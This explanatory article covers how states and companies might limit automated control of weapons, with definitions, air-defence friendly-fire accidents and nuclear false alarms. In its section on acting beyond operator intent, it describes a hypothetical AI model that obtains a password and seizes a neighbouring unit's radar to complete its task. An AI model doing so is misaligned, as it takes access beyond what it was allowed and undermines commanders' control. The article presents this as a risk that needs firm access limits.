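# Limits on automated control of weapons and military systems by states and AI companies

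## What automated control of military systems means

Automated control of a military system means that a machine, rather than a person, decides when the system acts or what it acts against. Examples are a naval gun that fires by itself at an incoming missile and a drone that searches an area for radars and dives on the one it finds. Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether to restrict such control. More recently, the companies that build AI models have joined the argument because armed forces want to use their products. The dispute is over whether states and companies can agree to keep some military decisions away from machines, and whether the agreement would hold under pressure from a war or a rival.

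On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that will build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for the whole US military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, gave their experts two more years to work on rules for autonomous weapons. The members did not decide whether those rules will be binding, the Turkish broadcaster Anews reported. Agreement is difficult partly because the parties often use the same words for different machines.

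### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is a single attack on a target, with seven steps: detect, track, identify, select, decide, fire and assess. There are other ways to divide it, such as the observation, orientation, decision and action in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The seven-step division is more useful here because it separates the highly controversial steps from those that cause little controversy.

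A warship may, for example, carry a close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun that a radar aims at missiles in the last seconds of their approach. The radar picks up an object low over the water (detect) and measures its course and speed (track). Software compares the movement with a stored profile of an anti-ship missile and labels the object hostile (identify). If several objects are approaching, the software ranks them and marks one for attack (select). A person or the machine then gives the command to fire (decide), the gun shoots (fire), and the radar shows whether the object has broken up or is still coming (assess).

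A machine can take every one of these steps, and the reason to let it is speed. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds. If four arrive together, a crew that has to approve each shot will probably lose the ship.

Machines already detect, track and identify targets in many weapons that nobody calls autonomous. The argument is about the words "select" and "decide". When the crew of the warship switches the gun to automatic, they still make a decision, but they make it earlier and it covers every object that matches the profile while the mode is on. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, puts this at the centre of its case for new rules. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the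 user of such a weapon does not choose the specific target and probably will not know which one it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will come.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. For example, a gun may track a missile but fire only when an officer presses a key. With a human on the loop, the gun fires unless the officer stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack once the system is active.

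The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track, identify and prioritise targets, time the shot and home in by itself, as long as the operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Autonomous weapons include operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override before they do unacceptable damage.

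The two vocabularies match only roughly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, but it also describes a case that does not fit neatly. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which counts as a specific target group under the Directive, though a type of tank would not. Twenty minutes have passed since aircraft spotted the formation, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one, since it would have to judge which tanks had belonged to the group a person chose.

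There are two rival standards for how much human involvement is enough. United States policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not require anyone to approve each attack. According to Just Security, US diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the weapon and its surroundings. Many supporters of a treaty prefer "meaningful human control", which means having enough understanding, time and power to decide on an attack and to stop it. That phrase is also imprecise. When the CCW's expert group adopted a text on human control and judgment in September 2026, Turkey stated that these terms created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript.

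Decision-support systems are hard to classify under these labels. They recommend targets or actions to a person, who then decides. Formally that person is in the loop, and the ICRC excludes such systems from its definition of autonomous weapons. In practice, the person's control depends largely on how carefully they check the recommendations. An officer who approves every one adds little to the decision. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking "automation bias".

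### Three definitions and one loitering munition

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. One example, the Israeli Harpy from the early 1990s, searches for and attacks enemy radars. Definitions differ on whether the Harpy belongs among the weapons that worry governments.

The U.S. Department of Defense considers a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Harpy can do this, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous by that definition. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words but adds that, after a person activates the weapon, it attacks when a sensor reading matches a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat or speed of a type of vehicle. A weapon doesn't need AI to fit this description, which covers both a Harpy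 set off by a radar emission and a mine set off by a footstep. The Department of Defense's directive does not apply to mines.

China approaches the matter from the other end and describes the weapons it would ban. These "unacceptable" systems have five characteristics:

- a sufficiently lethal payload;
- no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- no way to stop the operation once it has started;
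- killing regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- learning that expands the system's functions beyond human expectations.

China's proposed ban would apply only to weapons with all five characteristics. Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) calls this line remarkably narrow and notes that China kept to it throughout the 2025 talks. The Harpy falls outside the ban because it attacks only radars. Even a simple anti-personnel mine would not be covered, because it does not learn.

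| Definition | Simple anti-personnel mine | Harpy | Software that only recommends targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Defense: autonomous weapon | Outside | Arguably inside | Outside |
| ICRC: autonomous weapon | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| China: "unacceptable" weapon | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The comparison is a little unfair to China because its list covers what to prohibit, while the other two cover what to regulate. ICRC would not ban the Harpy either. The prohibitions it proposes cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and weapons that target human beings. It would place a radar-hunting munition under binding limits on area, duration and the presence of civilians. China would let each state choose its own measures for "acceptable" weapons, which people must be able to suspend at any time. A munition that attacks only radars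 but that nobody can call back fits neither of China's two categories.

Other loitering munitions change category depending on how their owners use them. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has advertised them as having an operator on the loop. In 2023, however, its chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which would put a human in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on both its technical capacity and the choice to let it act alone.

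The wording that the CCW experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 leans towards defining an autonomous weapon by its capacity. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. Read literally, it could cover an Altius even when an officer approves every strike. The experts also replaced "functionally integrated combination", the phrase in an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), with components "operating together". The Chair said that the meaning had not changed, but Aurel Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In a network, one sensor may find the target, a second computer confirm it and a third unit fire, and the roles may change with each engagement. Under the looser wording,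 a sensor that is not a weapon might count as part of one because it could contribute to an attack.

### Acting beyond operator intent

A weapon that meets any of these definitions may still hit the wrong target. The Pentagon calls this an "unintended engagement", meaning an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack, including civilian damage beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. "Beyond operator intent" is broader and covers any action by a military system, whether or not it leads to a shot, that the people in charge neither intended nor authorised. Such actions have four causes, which the warship example can illustrate.

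The most familiar is malfunction. A software error misplaces a track, say, and the gun fires at a friendly helicopter.

A system can also make an error when every component works as designed, because its designers did not foresee the situation. For example, a damaged friendly aircraft returning low and fast with its identification signal dead can match the system's profile of a missile. An enemy decoy causes the same kind of error, but an intruder who corrupts the software causes a malfunction.

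Operators can misunderstand a weapon system even when it has no fault and nothing unusual has happened. For example, a crew may believe that a gun will fire only with their approval when it is in automatic mode.

The remaining cause is an AI model that pursues its task by means nobody authorised. Suppose a commander tells a model to keep the ship's picture of the surrounding airspace complete. The model lacks access to a neighbouring unit's radar, so it obtains a password and takes control of the radar. The equipment works and nobody has misread a display, but the model has pursued its goal in a way its operators had not permitted, which a gun with fixed rules cannot do.

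The U.S. Department of Defense lists causes of failure that correspond to the first three of these: malfunctions and coding errors; unanticipated situations and decoys; and human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. It does not list unauthorised means, although the Directive requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". These causes need different remedies. Testing finds malfunctions but often misses situations that nobody thought to test, and restricting where and for how long a weapon operates helps more with those. Training and clearer displays address misunderstanding. A model that may use unauthorised means needs firm limits on what it can access. Causes can also combine, as when an operator has to interpret an unusual flight path on a confusing display.

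### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. They must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The law also protects wounded and surrendering fighters and prohibits any weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit.

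These duties fall on people. ICRC concludes that before activating an autonomous weapon, a commander must judge whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active. This is feasible for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea, because a missile is a military objective by its nature and remains one. It is close to impossible for a drone that hunts fighters in a town, because a fighter may surrender between launch and strike, and a house is a military objective only in some circumstances, such as while the enemy is using it.

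The ICRC is arguing for a treaty, and parts of its legal interpretation are open to dispute. It acknowledges that opinions differ on when an "attack" by an autonomous weapon begins, and on whether ten strikes by one weapon are ten attacks or one. It counts each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. A state that counted the whole operation as one attack could try to justify the total expected harm rather than the harm expected from each strike.

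### Where a limit can be written

States can write a limit into a treaty, which binds those that join. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decides by consensus, so a single member can block one there. A government can also bind its own forces, as the Pentagon does with Directive 3000.09, and can change the rule on its own. A company can write a limit into a contract. The February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly about the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. A contract binds only its parties, so a competitor may sell without the restriction.

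Finally, engineers can build a limit into the system itself. A munition can disarm itself after half an hour or outside a set area, and a launcher can require a person's key to fire. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that systems may need to run at human speed so that a person has time to intervene. The CCW text of September 2026 gave design less attention than many states wanted. The final version dropped its references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The U.S. Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that operators can rapidly reprogram the autonomy software in its AI-enabled weapons. This makes errors easier to correct, but it may also let the owner remove a limit that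 exists only in software.

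## Accidents with automated air defence weapons

Since the early 1980s, air defence crews have used weapons that can fire without a person's command, and a few of these weapons have hit the wrong target. Military investigators examined most of these accidents using wreckage, recordings and witness accounts, so their reports are probably the most detailed evidence of how automated control fails in practice.

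The best-documented accidents involve the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft within eleven days, killing three airmen.

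### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

A Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado bomber at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was the second of two Tornados returning at night to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, and had just begun its descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

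The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer also checked for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, by comparing each object's flight with a stored profile. That profile was very broad because it covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not only those Iraq might have. A Tornado descending towards Ali Al Salem matched it, so the crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

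They then checked the object with identification friend or foe (IFF), an automatic exchange in which a radar sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft replies. They received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

Neither the Tornado's IFF nor the battery's was fully working. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the aircrew did not know about. The battery could interrogate aircraft in an encrypted mode but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely alone, not that a machine was in charge.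 With a fuller picture of the airspace, the battery's crew would probably have recognised the aircraft as friendly.

The board also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Five of the board's eight contributory factors concerned the Patriot and the way the Army used it. US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower account. It attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF and cleared the Patriot crew of negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two findings are compatible but suggest different remedies, namely repairing the aircraft's transponder and changing the weapon so that its target profile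 no longer fits a friendly bomber.

The Royal Air Force began to introduce an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. For changes to the Patriot, the board could only ask British liaison officers to follow up with the Americans.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, American commanders ordered Patriot batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but a battery could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. John Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's work on the accidents.

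On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 from central Iraq back to his aircraft carrier. According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which marked the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the operators at all three posts more confident that they were tracking a missile. Two Patriot missiles were fired, killing White.

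The summary does not explain how anyone could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile. According to Hawley, the computer was following a false track caused by electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. The first launcher to become ready fired. Near the expected point of impact, the interceptor turned on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

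Accounts of the order differ. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered two missiles launched, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the same investigation as describing an order to bring the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better. If the Post is right, people decided to fire on false information, whereas in Hawley's version nobody decided to fire, and the accident is a clear case of operators misunderstanding what their weapon would do. Hawley's version explains more, and he had reviewed the incident for the Army, but he is not a neutral witness because he had argued against the automatic mode for years.

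The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the fire-control officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### How the Army changed the Patriot

The quickest response was to restrict the Patriot units' authority to fire. The US Air Force, which controls air defence in a theatre of war, required them to get its specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before permission can be given, and Hawley concludes that the rule took the Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

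The Army also later changed the design, adding a setting called Weapon Safe that requires the operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, as Hawley explains in an earlier article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby but avoids the drawbacks. Weapon Safe would probably have saved White, if Hawley is right that nobody meant to fire. It might well not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down did consent, based on a symbol and an unanswered IFF signal, and a second request for consent would have given them no new information.

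Training changed less. Instructors added cases like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley's team also wanted long practice on difficult cases under expert instructors, and postings long enough for crews to become proficient. Units got extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the new teaching method, and routine transfers continued to break up crews. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory recorded that one unit, preparing for a test of new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006, completed its training events without meeting its performance objectives. Errors like those of 2003 continued in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

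The investigators wanted operators to have more control, but Hawley finds that people are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then intervening within a minute. Laboratory work on automation bias examines the same weakness. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the rules require.

### Two aircraft in 41,000 flights

US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements during the invasion, and two of them (18 per cent) destroyed friendly aircraft. The failure rate depends on what one counts.

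The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's record in the war. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, with some 60 Patriot units deployed, so the units had millions of possible occasions to observe a friendly aircraft. The two losses amount to one per 20,500 flights, or at most about one per million occasions. The Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles in the same period, roughly one for every 4,500 friendly flights.

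That ratio explains how a rare error could account for nearly a fifth of the shots. Suppose that a system engages all nine real missiles and wrongly engages a fraction *f* of friendly flights. The share of its shots that hit friends is then

41,000*f* / (41,000*f* + 9).

With *f* at one in 20,500, the result is 2/11, the 18 per cent observed. Bringing it below 1 per cent would require fewer than one error in about 450,000 flights. The same weapon would do far better by this measure in a mass attack. If 200 missiles arrived while 1,000 friendly aircraft were flying, a weapon with an error rate of one in 20,500 would shoot down an average of about 0.05 friendly aircraft.

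The automatic mode came from a setting of that second kind. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that its control logic derived from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s meant to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly objects would have been there, whereas almost everything in the sky over Kuwait was a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board likewise found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war. It recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

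These findings support limits on where and when crews may use an automatic mode more than they support a ban. The board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. Hawley also accepts that operators who had to approve each shot could not cope with a mass attack.

The board also criticised identification and communication. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. An Army briefing had already described electronic identification as having "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone".

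Nobody outside the military can calculate a true failure rate from this record. Investigators study shots that went wrong, but they have no comparable records of the times an operator stopped a mistaken one. For the 1991 Gulf War, Hawley can offer only anecdotes of close calls. The Defense Science Board's full report remains classified.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Fifteen years before the Patriot accidents, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

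The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers that track many objects at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation compared the system's recordings with the crew's recollections. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code. Crew members reported that it was descending and gaining speed towards the ship, and one had associated it with a military code, which he had probably picked up from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The captain, who had less than four minutes to weigh the threat, believed he faced an Iranian F-14 fighter and authorised the shot.

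Aegis had measured the aircraft's height correctly. Fogarty attributed the crew's error to stress and to what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people fit new information to a situation they already expect. The crew had heard early on that the contact might be an F-14, and they were already in a battle.

The case is evidence against relying on human approval alone, because a person in the loop had correct data available and still killed 290 civilians. An automatic system might not have done better, since it would have needed a rule for telling an airliner from a fighter, and the Tornado accident shows how such a rule can fail. Both accidents suggest that human approval is of little use unless the person has the time and means to check information from a screen or a colleague.

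In response, the Navy reviewed how Aegis displays showed altitude and began a training research programme on how teams make decisions under stress. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

### Guns at close range

The Phalanx is a close-in gun like the one in the previous section's warship example. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar, as an Iraqi missile approached. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. The gun was working as designed, but the Missouri was behind the chaff, and four rounds hit it. Nobody died.

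In June 1996 a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target over the Pacific. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still in range. The remedy is a procedure that requires the crew to wait until the towing aircraft is clear before enabling the gun. Neither accident led to any publicly known change in policy on automatic fire.

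The accident at Lohatlha, a South African army training ground, was far deadlier. On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung round during a live-fire exercise and fired along a line of neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers. The weapon can aim by computer, and early press reports suggested a software fault, but the military inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a broken pin. If the inquiry was right, the remedy is better design and maintenance, and the accident is weak evidence about the risks of machines choosing targets. People still cite it as a case of a robot gun going out of control. No full technical report is public, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

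### Recent accidents, 2024 to 2026

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The crew of the downed aircraft ejected and survived. Like the Vincennes, the Gettysburg carries Aegis, and its captain decided to fire, but this time much of the equipment was giving him a false picture of the situation.

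The Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking the carrier group that night, and the ships had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The data link that shares aircraft positions had failed for about three hours. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was also faulty, but the sailors on watch believed that both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes how the returning jets were labelled "unknown" rather than "friendly". The cruiser then mistook them for cruise missiles and fired one missile at each of two jets. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

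Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They also found that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group. Automation contributed to the accident by giving the crew bad information, but it did not fire the weapon. The Navy relieved the captain of command, spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started fifteen training initiatives. The IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. The public version of the investigation report omits many of its conclusions.

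The friendly-fire losses of the 2026 war with Iran offer even less evidence about automation. On 2 March three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses* (Britzky, Regan and colleagues, 2026) reported Central Command's statement that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. According to Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, later press reports instead said that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country's airspace. Officials have not confirmed this.

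On 4 December an American F-16 went down off Oman, and the pilot survived. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that people familiar with the initial review believe another American fighter hit it. The official investigation is still open. If these early accounts are right, pilots fired in both cases. Friendly fire is common even without automatic weapons, so two Patriot accidents alone cannot show that automation makes it more likely.

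In August 2025 Reuters reported two accidents with unmanned boats during US Navy trials off California. In one, a drone boat stalled, and a second ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing that boat's captain into the water. Reuters' sources blamed human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. The Navy paused a contract with the software supplier. No weapons were fired, but the boats moved in ways their operators did not intend. The Navy has published no investigation comparable to the one on the Gettysburg.

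### Normal accidents and high reliability

Researchers disagree about whether better organisation can prevent such accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in technologies that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly that nobody has time to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. Extra safeguards may not help, since they add parts that can interact.

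The rival theory began with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers. These organisations have few disasters even though their operations are complex, fast and dangerous. The researchers attributed this to constant training, staff who back up and check each other, letting junior staff halt an operation, and close attention to small errors. On this view, the Army could avoid Patriot accidents by running its units in the same way.

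The loss of the F/A-18 strongly supports Perrow's argument. Commanders had added the standby setting as a safeguard after the loss of the Tornado, but in combination with the automatic mode, it gave an order to prepare the effect of an order to fire. Two batteries and a command centre should have corrected each other's mistakes, but each took the others' reports as confirmation. According to Hawley, the accident also required a false track and a friendly aircraft in just the wrong place, a combination that training exercises were unlikely to have included.

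The Tornado accident fits Perrow's theory less well, because it looks more like neglect than an unforeseeable interaction. Missing codes, a missing radio link, an overly broad profile and an unreported IFF fault are ordinary defects, and the Army or the Royal Air Force could have fixed each one beforehand. Hawley had also set out the problems of automated air defence in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in 2003.

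Hawley draws on both theories. He calls the Patriot losses normal accidents in Perrow's sense, but also says that Patriot units did not meet the standard of a high-reliability organisation in 2003 or in 2017. High-reliability theory is hard to test because its supporters can explain any accident by saying that the unit was not reliable enough. A fair test would compare Patriot units that had expert, stable crews with ordinary units over many engagements, but no such comparison exists.

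The Gettysburg's carrier group is a closer test, because aircraft carriers are the standard example of high reliability. During one deployment, from September 2024 to May 2025, the group around the carrier Harry S. Truman lost three F/A-18s, one of them shot down by the Gettysburg, and the carrier collided with a merchant ship. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists causes that the Berkeley researchers would recognise: too little training together, weak backup on the cruiser, poor maintenance and too few people. The researchers could reasonably reply that the group had lost the habits that make carriers safe, but it lost them in combat, when a weapon's safety depends most on its crew. A limit on automated fire that relies on crew skill would have to work under the same pressure.

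## False alarms in nuclear warning and the promise of human control

The crews who watch for a nuclear attack have a harder version of the Patriot crews' task. They have a few minutes to judge whether a computer is showing them a real attack, and they have never seen one. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet computers several times reported missiles that did not exist. Each time, people judged the report false, and these episodes have become the best-known argument for keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. The declassified records support this argument only in part, because in the American cases people had sensor data that contradicted the computer's report.

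### How the American warning system worked

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the country's missile warning system after a run of false alarms in 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes two separate ways of detecting an attack. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and ground radars then track the missile. A land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive from the Soviet Union, and one launched from a submarine could take much less.

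The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, that centre's backup, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. These three also received some satellite and radar data directly.

When the data looked threatening, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference. If the NORAD commander thought the threat might be real, more senior officers joined a threat assessment conference. The last step, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980. In the year and a half to June 1980, duty officers held 147 display conferences on possible threats to North America, about two a week. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference.

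Two sensors are much safer than one as long as their errors are unrelated. Suppose each falsely shows an attack during one hour in 10,000. Each sensor alone would raise a false alarm about every fourteen months. Both would be wrong in the same hour once in 100 million hours, or roughly 11,000 years. The calculation fails if both signals pass through one computer, because a single fault can then corrupt both. In the worst American alarms, the fault was in the shared computers at NORAD.

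### The test scenario, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which accompanies a collection of declassified records, technicians were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Early press reports said someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion.

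The best official account of the false alarm is Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute of the alarm, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the sensor data did not support NORAD's display. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had found no missiles. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

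By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board. Brown reported that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert, but some later accounts are more alarming. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft, and Kimball (2019) also says that bomber and missile forces were on full alert. Brown was writing for the president within two weeks, so his account is probably more reliable, although he had his own department to defend. His timing is less certain. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on its screens, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's report of a conclusive all-clear in under six minutes.

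Brown found the outcome reassuring because people had been able to use their judgment to override a computer's mistake. NORAD banned anyone from connecting a test computer to the main system without warning the other posts. By September 1980 it had also begun using a separate test facility outside its headquarters.

Robert Gates, a later Defense Secretary, wrote that William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski with a now-famous phone call at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June is probably right, since the alarm that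 night began at 2:26 a.m. and its false counts consisted of twos and zeros.

Odom had received an earlier call about a missile supposedly launched by a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* records that he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. The call probably concerned the false alarm of 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook a falling rocket body for a missile.

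### The faulty chip, May and June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980 a chip in the device that composed the messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Brown described the results to Carter in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. On 3 June it showed two missiles, and then 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, but within two minutes SAC had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false report, the display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screens also began to show attacks, including 220 missiles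 that had supposedly already landed.

The duty officers soon suspected an error because, according to Hart and Goldwater, the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.

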